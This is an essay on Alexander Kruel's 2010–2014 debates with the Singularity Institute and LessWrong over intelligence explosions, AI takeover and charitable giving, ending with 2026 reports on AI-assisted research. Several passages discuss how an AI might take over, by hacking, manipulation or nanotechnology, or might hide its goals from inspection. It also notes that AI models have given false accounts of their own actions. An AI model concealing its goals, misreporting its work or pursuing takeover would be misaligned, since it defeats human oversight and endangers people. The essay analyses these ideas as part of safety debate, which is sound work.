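# Alexander Kruel's criticism of the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 2010–2014

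## Kruel's first questions to the Singularity Institute

Alexander Kruel, who posts under the name XiXiDu, is a German blogger who took part in the online community LessWrong and gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Between 2010 and 2014 he became one of the Institute's most persistent critics. He doubted that an AI would improve itself as fast as the Institute's staff feared, and that donors had good reason to prefer the Institute to other charities. He also objected to how the community handled a post about a vengeful future AI, which people now call Roko's basilisk.

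The Singularity Institute (SIAI), founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a small American charity that worked on the safety of advanced AI. Its best-known researcher, the self-taught Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog on rationality. By then he had written most of the Sequences, several hundred linked posts on reasoning, science and AI, many of them on an earlier blog that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Nobody at the Institute was close to building an AI. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked what the staff were doing, the answer included two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing and a plan by Michael Vassar, who led the Institute, for an expert panel on confusing subjects such as nutrition.

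Kruel questioned an argument that runs roughly as follows. People may well build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Those tasks include AI research, so the system could improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky and his circle called the resulting rapid rise far beyond human ability an intelligence explosion, or "foom". Nothing in that process makes the system's goals good for people, and Yudkowsky thought that most possible artificial minds would be harmful and that most intuitive recipes for a safe one would fail. Somebody therefore has to work out in advance how to build a Friendly AI, his name for a very powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Few people were trying, so the work deserved money now. Luke Muehlhauser, a later head of the Institute, summarized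 the case for donating in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that many people have reason to care about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, and that AI is probably the most important of them. He also argued that the Institute can buy many kinds of AI risk reduction more efficiently than other groups can.

### The post of August 2010

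Kruel published *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* on LessWrong in August 2010, and it drew over 600 comments. He said he had thought about it for about ten minutes and pasted most of it together from earlier remarks. Yudkowsky had deleted a post by the user Roko some weeks before. Kruel admitted in the comments that the reaction to that post was what really bothered him, though his questions covered much more.

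Kruel first asked for data. Supporters of the Institute multiplied probabilities by enormous stakes, and he could not find out where the probabilities came from. Each estimate seemed to rest on other estimates, and he called the whole structure "a castle in the air". Such a structure can be consistent and still be fiction, and Kruel said he did not have the education to tell whether this one was fiction. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky defends at length in the Sequences. It holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Kruel granted that it might be the best interpretation available, but he thought it was a poor basis for further conclusions, and he thought the same of superhuman AI.

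The example was unlucky because it invited a quarrel about physics. Kruel found a better one in the comments. If somebody announced that a new particle collider had a 75 percent chance of destroying the world, people would ask how he got the number and what independent physicists thought of it. Few would be satisfied if he replied that he had a bunch of good arguments, or asked whether anyone had better data.

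Kruel also asked why, if the danger was so great, Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, were not using all their influence to warn people, and why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky did not signal their support. He saw no peer review or third-party examination, "yet people are willing to donate considerable amounts of money". The educated people he talked to elsewhere did not dismiss the idea out of hand, but told him that it left too many questions open to justify neglecting nearer dangers.

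Kruel revised the text in January 2011 without changing its conclusions, so the current version differs slightly from the one the commenters answered. Their replies quote some of what he removed, including a list of claims he felt unable to judge, one of which was that Yudkowsky was "the right and only person who should be leading". The first version also had the phrase "exponential evolving superhuman AI", now just "superhuman AI", and listed the science fiction writer Charles Stross among the people whose calm needed explaining. Several of the harshest replies criticize these details, which makes those replies seem stranger beside the current text than they were.

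### The replies

Yudkowsky first asked whether Kruel had read the posts on quantum mechanics. He thought it worth finding out what had gone wrong if Kruel had read them and was still unconvinced, but found his distrust of the Institute unsurprising if he had not. Yudkowsky also complained that Kruel had raised a handful of small puzzles instead of one clear case of an argument failing. When readers voted the post up anyway, he classed Kruel among the "noisemakers" who take up attention and never help.

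Kruel answered that he was a donor and recommended the Institute all over the web. Yudkowsky apologised, wrote that he had completely misclassified him, and added that a critic who supported the Institute should say so. Other members pointed out that Kruel had said so, though the revised text no longer includes this. The apology concerned Kruel's sincerity, but the merit of his questions did not depend on whether he had donated.

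Yudkowsky then went through the questions in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* one by one, in a hurry because he was preparing for the Institute's annual conference. On the probabilities, he told Kruel to compare a future in which people build AIs and none takes off with a future in which one does, and to ask which makes more sense. He argued that doubting only the second was not neutral, and that suspending judgment was "not a realistic policy". He also said that scientists would not review very long arguments that brought them no prestige. He said the evidence for foom was in his debate with Hanson, which he told Kruel to read several times. Kruel replied that he had never come across it. This counts against him, since he was disputing a conclusion without knowing the main text in its favour. It also reflects badly on the Institute that a donor who spent his days on its founder's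 blog had missed it.

Yudkowsky answered the "castle in the air" criticism by arguing that the key claims were mostly "antipredictions", statements that sound bold only because the listener starts from an oddly narrow expectation. One example is the claim that AIs will think fast. Human speed is a small range among all the speeds at which a machine might run, so it would be surprising if machines ended up in that range. On this view, the hundreds of posts answer objections to a few simple points rather than building a tall stack of premises. He allowed a partial exception for the argument about recursive self-improvement, which he conceded was approaching complicated.

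That is a large exception, because Kruel most doubted that an AI could improve itself quickly. The argument is also weak in claiming that most possible minds are unfriendly, because that requires some way of counting possible minds, and engineers do not pick designs at random. One commenter objected that most possible artificial minds are neither friendly nor unfriendly, and that the claims were antipredictions only if one started from the metal men of science fiction. Kruel replied that an antiprediction based on no more information than the prediction it attacks can weaken that prediction but hardly overturn it. This seems right. Yudkowsky had given a reason to drop the assumption that AI will stay near the human level, but that reason alone did not give donors a number they could use.

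Other commenters tried to supply evidence of the kind Kruel had asked for. He had written that he knew of none for minds that stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Gwern Branwen, a regular on the site, asked what he would accept, and offered three cases:

- the algorithms of the Netflix contest, a competition to predict film ratings, which found connections in the data that made no sense to people;
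- a circuit that an evolutionary program had designed, with parts that were connected to nothing and yet necessary for it to work;
- the chess program Rybka, with a rating of 3265 against Garry Kasparov's best of 2851. New grandmasters stand at about 2500, so Rybka was further above Kasparov than Kasparov had been above them.

Kruel said that this came closer than anything before it, but that chess was too far from the ability to overpower humanity. Both reactions are fair. The cases make it hard to believe that human ability is a natural ceiling, at least where a task has a clear score, but they do not show a system that is better at everything or one that improves by working on itself. Another commenter, soreff, offered a small piece of evidence that such self-improvement may be limited. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can compile its own code.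 This makes it faster and leaves time for a more thorough second pass, but the gains gradually stop. Branwen objected that a compiler must preserve what the code does, a limit that need not apply to an AI.

The question about experts rested partly on a mistake, because Vinge had given a public warning years earlier. One reply quoted it, including the physical extinction of the human race among the possibilities he listed. Another commenter cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than one half and thought an intelligence explosion quite likely to follow. Chalmers had not said so in public until the Institute invited him to its conference, and he reported a stigma around the subject, so experts' silence is weaker evidence of disbelief than Kruel supposed. But someone else cited the AI researcher Peter Norvig, from memory and without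 a reference, as thinking that work on AGI should wait another couple of decades.

Kruel also conflated whether the danger is real with whether the Institute is the place to send money. An expert could share all of Yudkowsky's fears and still not donate to it. GiveWell (2010) had separated the two questions in June of that year. It wrote on its blog of "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but it did not find the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

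Readers disagreed about whether the post deserved this attention. One asked whether it amounted to more than "I can't be bothered to read the Sequences". Another, Furcas, did not think it was any good and had voted for it only to get an answer out of Yudkowsky. A third suspected that a significant number of members shared Kruel's doubts but kept quiet because they could not put them into words or feared ridicule, and thought the tone of the thread justified that fear. HughRistik argued that people who ask for money owe their donors a justification at several levels of detail, even if that means repeating themselves. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, agreed with Kruel that it lacked "concise, exhaustive, accessible treatments" of its case.

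### The reading list

In March 2012, Kruel again faced the demand that he do the reading first, this time in the comments on a longer and more careful post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, asked whether he had read all of the Sequences. He had not, and said that it would take him half a year and that he would rather improve his mathematics. He later said that he had read "maybe 30 posts" and found no flaws in them, though he felt that there were huge ones. Another member called this astonishing, noting that Kruel had written 82 posts in a year and a half.

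Alexander did not want to shut him out of the discussion, which he thought would be rude, but he asked how likely such a critic was to be right. He described two extremes. In one, a believer unfairly tells an atheist that she may not argue until she has read every theologian since Augustine. In the other, somebody who knows nothing of medicine corrects a neurosurgeon's technique, and the surgeon tells him, with some justification, that his opinion is worthless. Alexander was not sure what distinguished the two cases, or which one this resembled.

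One plausible difference is that outsiders can check a surgeon without learning surgery, by counting the patients who recover. Nobody could check a theory of future AI that way in 2012. This makes the case somewhat more like the theologian's, but not entirely, since arguments about AI at least concern things that will either happen or not.

Alexander had a more personal reason for asking. He had once held views much like Kruel's, and the Sequences had changed his mind, so his simplest guess was that they would change Kruel's too. Kruel asked which posts had done it. Alexander went through the list and was surprised to find hardly any that argued the point directly. He pointed to the debate with Hanson and two related posts, and wondered whether he had been swayed by a gradual change of outlook or just by noticing that a very clever author believed it. His answer weakened his case, because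 if the argument for an intelligence explosion is in a handful of texts, a critic should read those but doesn't need to read the several hundred other posts before having an opinion.

Kruel replied that informed people disagreed too. He named Hanson, John Baez, Ben Goertzel, Katja Grace (a former visiting fellow at the Institute) and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, whose own critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), appeared two months later. He said they had all read the Sequences but offered no proof, and Alexander seemed taken aback to hear it of Goertzel. Kruel also cited Alexander's own survey of the site, in which 38.5 percent of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences and only 16.5 percent considered unfriendly AI the most fearsome existential risk. Even if everyone in the smaller group had read that much, more than half of the heavy readers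 must have put something else first. But someone who ranked AI second or third could still want a good deal of money spent on it, and another member replied that he had ranked it lower himself without sharing Kruel's attitude.

The dissenters show that a person can read the material and remain unconvinced, so the reply "read the Sequences" does not refute a critic. They lend much less support to Kruel's own objections, because Hanson and Karnofsky had different reasons, and their knowledge of the material did not give Kruel the same knowledge. Alexander's point still holds in a modest form. A critic who has skipped the best statement of a view will often repeat objections that its author has already answered, and other people may reasonably decline to answer them again.

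In the same thread, Kruel wrote that he did not find superhuman AI all that speculative and was glad somebody like Yudkowsky was thinking about it. He said he would never have criticised the Institute if its people had claimed only that AI might pose a risk and needed careful study. He could not accept their confidence, or their use of it in asking for money.

His later criticism, together with Karnofsky's, appeared in this order:

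- 1 November 2010: *What I would like the SIAI to publish*
- 8 June 2011: *Requirements for AI to go FOOM*
- by March 2012: *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* and *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*
- March 2012: *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*
- May 2012: Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*
- by 4 August 2012: Kruel's index of his critical posts

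## Whether an intelligence explosion is likely

Kruel made his case against an intelligence explosion in two posts. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011) is a loose collection of reasons why an AI might improve itself slowly or not at all. Four months later, in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he sorted most of these reasons under five premises and argued that an AI can "go FOOM" only if all of them are true:

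- P1: fast, and therefore dangerous, self-improvement is logically possible;
- P2: it is physically possible;
- P3: it is economically feasible;
- P4: it is the default outcome when people create an AGI;
- P5: people develop AGI quickly.

Premises P6 to P9 concern the Institute itself. Yudkowsky had told Kruel in 2010 that the argument for foom rests on a few simple points. Kruel thought the argument was "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many things have to be true together, so the conclusion is much less probable than any single step sounds.

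### Reasons to expect slow progress

Most of Kruel's argument concerns diminishing returns. He compared intelligence to a searchlight for things that nobody knew to look for. A smarter AI has a brighter light, but the next useful discovery may also be farther away. An intelligence explosion requires the AI's ability to make discoveries to grow faster than the difficulty of making them.

In a hypothetical case where each improvement doubles the speed at which an AI does research, the outcome depends on how much more work each improvement takes than the one before. If it takes three times as much, each step lasts one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows down. If it takes only one and a half times as much, each step lasts three quarters as long, and an infinite series of improvements finishes in four times the time that the first one took. Neither Kruel nor the Institute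 had a measurement of how fast the work grows relative to research speed. Kruel nevertheless doubted in 2011 that the chance of an explosion was "easily larger than 1%".

Kruel leaned towards the pessimistic ratio because he thought that important discoveries depend on luck. Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, did not know when he studied fractals that film-makers would use them to draw landscapes. A society makes such discoveries because many people with different aims follow unpromising leads at once, and Kruel doubted that a single AI with one simple goal would do so. Branwen answered that simple chess and Go programs routinely produce surprising moves, and that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would notice if it was doing too little speculative research. His answer seems good, since a program with one goal can still try things at random.

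Kruel's point about experiments is harder to answer. Much knowledge comes from trying things in the world, and thinking faster does not make events in the world happen faster. He asked how an emulated human toddler, confined to a computer, could quickly become a master manipulator, and why an abstract AI without a toddler's inborn abilities should do better.

A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* stated the doubt about logical possibility more precisely than Kruel had. Designing circuits and managing memory involve versions of the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. If there is no such method, as most computer scientists believe, further improvements to an AI's own hardware and software might soon require too much computation. The commenter also noted that such results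 concern the worst cases, and that the cases an engineer meets may be far easier.

Kruel illustrated the problem of economic feasibility with antimatter. Half a gram would have the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, but at the production rates he cited, it would take two billion years to make. He argued that an AI would likewise depend on an industrial economy, with chip factories that cost billions. It would need resources to improve itself, but would have to get them with the intelligence it already had. It might buy shares in chip manufacturers or deceive people into building things for it, but he thought this would be slow and people would ask questions.

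Kruel also expected designers to set limits. The standard example of a dangerous AI was a paperclip maximizer, which turns the whole universe into paperclips because nobody told it to stop. Kruel found it odd that engineers good enough to build such an AI would forget to limit the time, space and energy it could use. He wrote that a question-answering machine built by Apple would not devote the universe to checking whether 1+1 hides a contradiction in arithmetic, because other customers would be waiting. His argument is reasonable for ordinary products, but it assumes that the designers know how to state the limits correctly.

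On P5, Kruel saw no evidence of a single principle whose discovery would let people grow a superhuman mind overnight. He expected people to improve specialised programs gradually over a long time, learning from small mistakes along the way.

Kruel's argument from the lack of visible alien AIs is weaker. He suggested that if runaway AIs were common, astronomers should see the results of one somewhere. A commenter replied that life may very rarely get as far as building AI. A friendly AI that spread through space would also be about as visible as a hostile one, so the lack of sightings is little evidence about which kind to expect.

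### Counting the premises

Kruel gave no probabilities for the five premises. If they were independent and each had a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, even though each premise is likely on its own.

Branwen objected that the premises overlap. As another commenter spelled out, anything economically feasible must be physically possible, and anything physically possible must be logically possible. P3 therefore implies P1 and P2, so the three together are exactly as probable as P3 alone. This leaves three factors of 0.8, whose product is 0.51, making foom slightly more likely than not.

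In Branwen's own illustration, nobody may be more than 99 percent sure of anything. Confidence in a theory with two parts can then reach at most 98 percent. If a critic splits each part into three and applies the same cap to every piece, the maximum falls to 94 percent, although the theory has not changed.

Kruel admitted that he had been "simply wrong" to count twice, but he conceded more than he had to. He explained that he had meant each premise to lower the probability further, because something can be logically possible but physically impossible, or physically possible but far too expensive. A commenter showed him how to express this by making each probability conditional on the premises before it. If 0.8 is the chance that fast self-improvement is economically feasible *given* that it is physically possible, and so on down the chain, the total is 0.33 after all. The mistake is to estimate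 the overall probability of economic feasibility and then multiply it by the probability of physical possibility, which the estimate already takes into account.

The correction weakens the 1 percent figure more. Five independent premises have a joint probability of 1 percent if each has a probability of about 0.4, but with only three, each must have a probability of about 0.2. Justifying probabilities that low requires strong arguments against P3, P4 and P5 in particular, and Kruel mostly argued that nobody knows whether they are true.

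Branwen also denied that every premise is necessary. If foom can happen without some of them, the product is at best a lower bound. Another commenter argued that P4 and P5 are unnecessary. Explosive self-improvement need not be the default outcome, since one careless project among many would be enough, and foom could happen a thousand years from now. The second point partly misreads Kruel, because P5 was about a sudden breakthrough, not an early date. Still, a slow approach to AGI could end in a fast takeoff. Dropping both premises would raise the product to 0.8, but this would only be the chance that foom is feasible, and somebody would still have to build a machine capable of it.

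A third reader thought Kruel focused too much on self-improvement, since an AI that soon stopped improving itself might still get far ahead of humans through a few crucial optimizations, or by spreading over spare hardware and running as a society of copies. Kruel promised to look at these cases. His first reaction was that people with good tools might be able to do whatever such an AI could.

### A hundred experts in ancient Rome

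Much of the thread was about an analogy Kruel had put under P1. He imagined sending 100 world-renowned scientists and military strategists back to the Roman Empire with machine guns. Their knowledge stood for what an AI could work out by thinking, the guns for the supercomputer it runs on, and the empire for present-day society. Kruel thought the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition. He thought knowing how modern things work would not help the visitors much, because it takes a whole technological civilisation to produce a smartphone.

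Alexander replied with a single line, "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards...", referring to the small force with which Hernán Cortés set out against the Aztecs. Kruel answered that the Spaniards had local allies, and that most of the region's cultures were intact afterwards and took more than a hundred years to defeat. Alexander admitted that his reply had been a cheap shot, but asked whether Kruel would feel vindicated if a future history book reported that superintelligences with trillions of nanobots had needed 170 years to finish off the last human resistance, under the crust of a moon of Jupiter. He thought one Spaniard with smallpox might be a better comparison anyway. Kruel's point about local allies doesn't help his case much either, since an AI could also recruit people who have their own quarrels.

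The commenter Bugmaster defended a more careful version of the analogy, arguing that a modern engineer in ancient Rome could enslave a continent and still not make one computer chip, and would need perhaps a century to make any real progress. Someone objected that an AI might have thousands of years of thinking time while people were still discussing what to do. Another reader, asr, pointed out that the century would be taken up by other people's work, which would not speed up if the planner thought faster.

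Kruel conceded that his post would be obsolete if advanced nanotechnology came first, because an AI with machines that assemble things molecule by molecule could take over the world. So he accepted that a superior intellect could win with the right tools, but disputed that it could get them quickly. He said he had written the post to make people explain how an AI would take over in practice. Branwen replied that people had offered dozens of scenarios, and that critics can fault any scenario until somebody carries it out. Bugmaster answered that he had massive doubts about these scenarios, well beyond the uncertainty that comes with any prediction.

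In *How would you take over Rome?* (2012), Alexander then asked readers, as a game, to plan a takeover starting alone in the year 1 AD. He thought an AI would find the modern world easier to take over, for two reasons. It would have both more knowledge and more raw intelligence than the people around it, whereas modern people have more knowledge than the Romans but hardly more intelligence. A high-tech civilisation also gives a genius more to work with, such as nuclear launch systems to hack. He therefore proposed Rome as an upper bound on the difficulty of taking over the modern world. That bound is shaky, because many of the plans relied on knowing what would happen next, such as which of the emperor's heirs were about to die, and an AI would not know its own future in this way. One reader came close to Kruel's view, arguing that inventions tend to appear almost as soon as they are practical,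 and that early steam engines were poor because the metal was.

### Whether an AI could hide its goals, and whether it would care about ours

Kruel also thought that an AI could not conceal a plan for world domination. "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection", he wrote. He argued that to improve itself without losing its goals, an AI has to understand its own workings and predict what its successors will do. If it can do that, its makers can use the same methods to understand and predict the AI. Otherwise, it can't know whether a change serves its goals.

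Branwen replied that he could not predict the next move of his own chess program, and that programmers hold contests in writing harmful code that looks innocent. But asr expected developers to build an AI that they could debug, with its goals and plans stored where they could inspect them. Bugmaster agreed in principle, but said that big software projects are full of code written in a hurry just before a deadline. Kruel added that a plot against humanity would also require actions, which people would notice. Branwen accepted this, but thought they might notice too late. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that an AI changes itself carelessly and loses its original goals, which would not make it any safer.

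This part of the case is weaker now, because Kruel and asr imagined a program that people write line by line. Developers now train large networks instead. They can read every number in a network but usually cannot tell what the numbers do together. AI models have also produced false accounts of their own actions.

Kruel and another critic, Richard Loosemore, made the related argument that a dangerous AI would have to understand people well enough to outwit all of them, yet be stupid enough to misread an instruction such as "make people happy". Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong writer, answered in 2013 that such an AI might understand the instruction perfectly but have no goal of following it. It would act on its own goals, which would come from the "seed", the simple early program its makers wrote. They could not ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it would not exist yet.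 If they got the goals slightly wrong, the AI would later see the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

Kruel replied with the example of a robot that attends university and kills a student who is standing in its way. He argued that programmers who failed that badly would also have built a robot that breaks its own arm in the fight, or jumps from the fourth floor when it should take the stairs, and that such a robot is no threat to humanity. He added that each generation of software has to get better at doing what people mean to survive research and the market. Bensinger answered that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to repair faults that make it less capable, but no reason to repair faults that harm only people.

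Bensinger is right that understanding a wish does not imply sharing it. But Kruel's argument was about what developers are likely to build, and later events give it some support. Language models learned a good deal about what people mean from ordinary text, well before they could do much damage, and developers shape their behaviour with examples and corrections instead of fixing a goal in advance. However, tests and customers select for systems that behave well while people are watching, and Kruel's argument needed them to behave well at other times too.

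### The record up to 2026

In 2011 Kruel asked why nobody had seen a program teach itself chess "starting with nothing but the rules". DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. It began with random moves, played against itself, and after about four hours of training overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. An earlier program, TD-Gammon, had already learned backgammon by self-play in the early 1990s. AlphaZero refutes the suggestion that a program cannot quickly reach superhuman skill in a narrow field. It does not refute his argument about slow experiments, because a program can play a game of chess against itself in very little time. AlphaZero also depended on manufacturing, since it needed thousands of specialised chips.

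Kruel's remark about Fermat's Last Theorem has held up less well. Under P1 he had pointed out that the theorem took almost four hundred years to prove and that the proof runs to over a hundred pages, and he scorned the idea of an AI that could "magically" make itself smart enough for such things. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted that month, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. An internal model found the argument, which builds a counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. It is no longer plausible that machines can prove only what human mathematicians can. However, the model gained this ability because people had trained one generation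 of models after another for several years, at great expense, rather than by rewriting itself overnight. That is closer to the gradual development Kruel expected, although he expected it to come from specialised programs.

How much AI now speeds up AI research bears more directly on his doubts. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

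Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

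The two reports are compatible. Even if agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly, the other 54 percent would keep the total speed-up below a factor of two, and OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that people chose to hand over. The index would stay roughly steady despite much more AI help if discoveries were getting harder as fast as the tools improved, as Kruel suspected. It would also stay steady shortly before the help began to matter. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them alone and ever faster. Even so, his remark is in some tension with the October report, and the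 rise from 23 to 46 percent in seven months is a reason not to rely too heavily on the steady index.

Kruel's point about resources looks good at first sight, because no AI could secretly assemble the power and hardware for large data centres within a few days. According to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, by Asianet Newsable (November 2026), the International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030. The agency lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth.

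But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. An AI that found a better algorithm could use it on the chips it already had, without waiting for a new factory. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers have to run many experiments to learn which ideas work. So the industrial economy still limits how fast AI can improve, but less tightly than the Roman analogy implies. Kruel's time travellers had nobody to make their ammunition, whereas an AI at a large company would start out in a working data centre whose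 owners want it to do research.

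## Whether the Institute deserved donations

Somebody who expects an intelligence explosion still needs a reason to send money to the Singularity Institute in particular. Its supporters usually reasoned in terms of expected utility, multiplying the probability that AI destroys humanity by the value of everything humanity would lose. They then asked how far a donation would lower that probability. Kruel questioned the probability, the value, and the effect of a donation.

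### The chance of success

In the second half of *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel assumed that his five conditions for an intelligence explosion hold, and added four premises about the Institute:

- P6: it can solve Friendly AI;
- P7: it does not increase the risk from AI;
- P8: it does not cause something even worse;
- P9: it makes sense to support it now.

He illustrated P6 by comparing two dangers. If unfriendly AI has a 60 percent chance of wiping out humanity and another danger has a 10 percent chance, AI looks six times as important. But if the Institute has only a 1 percent chance of solving Friendly AI, its work lowers the risk by 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 on average. A group with a 6 percent chance of removing the smaller danger achieves the same reduction, because 0.1 × 0.06 is also 0.006. (Kruel used letters for the chances of success, so the 1 and 6 percent are only examples.)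 He thought people could easily underestimate the difficulty of Friendly AI by that much, since nobody even knew how to start on parts of it.

One reader objected that a Friendly AI would also protect people from most other dangers. In the example, this adds at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so it changes little. A more important objection is that Kruel compared whole problems, while a donor pays for a small part of one. Another commenter said the relevant quantity is how much a donation raises the chance that anybody solves Friendly AI. If a thousand people already work on the smaller danger and only five on Friendly AI, the next dollar may do more good if it goes to Friendly AI, even though that problem is harder.

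Kruel's doubts about P6 have held up. MIRI has not solved the problem, and in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve it. But a commenter pointed out in 2012 that P6 is not necessary, because the Institute could also succeed by preventing others from building AGI. Yudkowsky has since moved in that direction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

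Under P7, Kruel worried that research on Friendly AI might make AGI easier to build, and that the Institute could not protect its findings from spies or traitors. Yudkowsky took this danger seriously. Abram Demski, a doctoral student whom Kruel interviewed, recalled a phone call in which Yudkowsky asked whether he would publish the correct logic for an artificial mind if he found it. Demski said yes, which ended any prospect of their working together. Such secrecy may reduce the risk of leaks, but it also rules out the outside review that Kruel had requested since 2010. Publicity may have mattered more than leaks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind find funding. This supports Kruel's worry, although, as one of his readers noted, a charity may raise the risk in one way and still lower it overall.

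P8 concerns outcomes worse than extinction. Kruel feared that a "not quite friendly" AI might create a living hell, or that the Institute's own people might give an AI selfish goals. A commenter added that an AI with a faulty idea of human welfare might kill people to end their suffering, whereas a random AI might keep them in a sort of wildlife preserve. This comparison understates the danger of a random AI, which could equally use up what people need to live. The worry about near misses is reasonable, but it applies mainly to those who build such a system, and the Institute was nowhere near building one.

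For P9, Kruel quoted Karnofsky, who had told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that developing knowledge for the very distant future was probably a waste of time. By then, Karnofsky thought, somebody will have a tool, perhaps a narrow AI, that produces it far more efficiently. This holds only if the tool arrives well before the danger. A commenter also complained that P9 is the argument's conclusion, and that listing it as one of four premises makes the case for the Institute seem to depend on more separate claims than it does.

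Kruel wrote that he would give the Institute its share if he could allocate the world's resources, but would not choose it if he could support only one cause. These positions are in some tension, because a small donor's money adds to what everybody else gives. If the Institute was receiving less than its proper share, that was a reason to give it the next dollar. Kruel also called his opinion "highly volatile" and said he had at times thought the Institute was the best choice.

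### Vast stakes

With large enough stakes, even a tiny chance of success seems to justify a donation. Yudkowsky had described the problem with such reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars. He says our world is a simulation and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside it to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated operations, and the number is far larger than a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

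The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a strict calculation requires a probability for his story. In a standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the mugger can increase the number of victims much faster than the probability of his story falls. The expected loss from refusing him is then enormous. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but that an AI running on the formula would have no such instinct to stop it.

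Kruel quoted this remark in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* (December 2011), where he argued that formal theories of rationality were young and had known failures. If nobody would trust a superhuman AI built on these theories, he asked, why should people trust themselves when the same theories imply that they should do something drastic? He proposed to keep using the best methods but to draw a line at extreme actions, to demand more direct evidence for them, and to give more weight to the consequences of being wrong than to those of being right. He worried about how much damage a mistaken conclusion could do, and did not mind if it merely sounded weird.

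He also feared that the argument for donating to the Institute would commit people to giving forever. If they succeeded in building a Friendly AI, then by the same reasoning they might have to give all their resources to the AI, in case it found a way to outlive the universe. They would never get to enjoy their lives. One commenter replied that he cared enormously about the difference between a Friendly AI and extinction, and thought his money could affect it noticeably. He cared less about whether the AI spread to other universes, and his money would hardly affect that, so for him the obligation to give would end once a Friendly AI was built.

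Kruel's main example was quantum suicide, the idea that if the many-worlds interpretation is true, a person can risk death and expect to find himself alive in some branch. Kruel said he would not try it even if he were highly confident in that interpretation. Several readers answered that the interpretation gives no reason to try it, since the person dies in most branches. Kruel admitted that he had used the example in place of Roko's basilisk, which he could not discuss on the site.

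Yudkowsky replied that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to name the premise or step he rejects. Kruel could not, and said he could only voice his discomfort. Another reader defended him by pointing out that most people cannot find the flaw in a given design for a perpetual motion machine, yet rightly conclude that it will not work. But that conclusion rests on a well-tested law of physics, and Kruel had only his intuition to set against expected utility.

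A commenter objected that if a method is more reliable than a person's intuition, its faults are a reason to look for a better method but a poor reason to go back to intuition. Kruel agreed that people should test and improve the method, but the commenter asked what to do in the meantime when the method and intuition disagree. Kruel answered, "I simply have no clue." A rule that came up later in the thread was to lower the value of the suspicious option as far as intuition suggests, and to choose it anyway if it still comes out best. People can follow this rule, but it can give any answer, depending on their intuitions.

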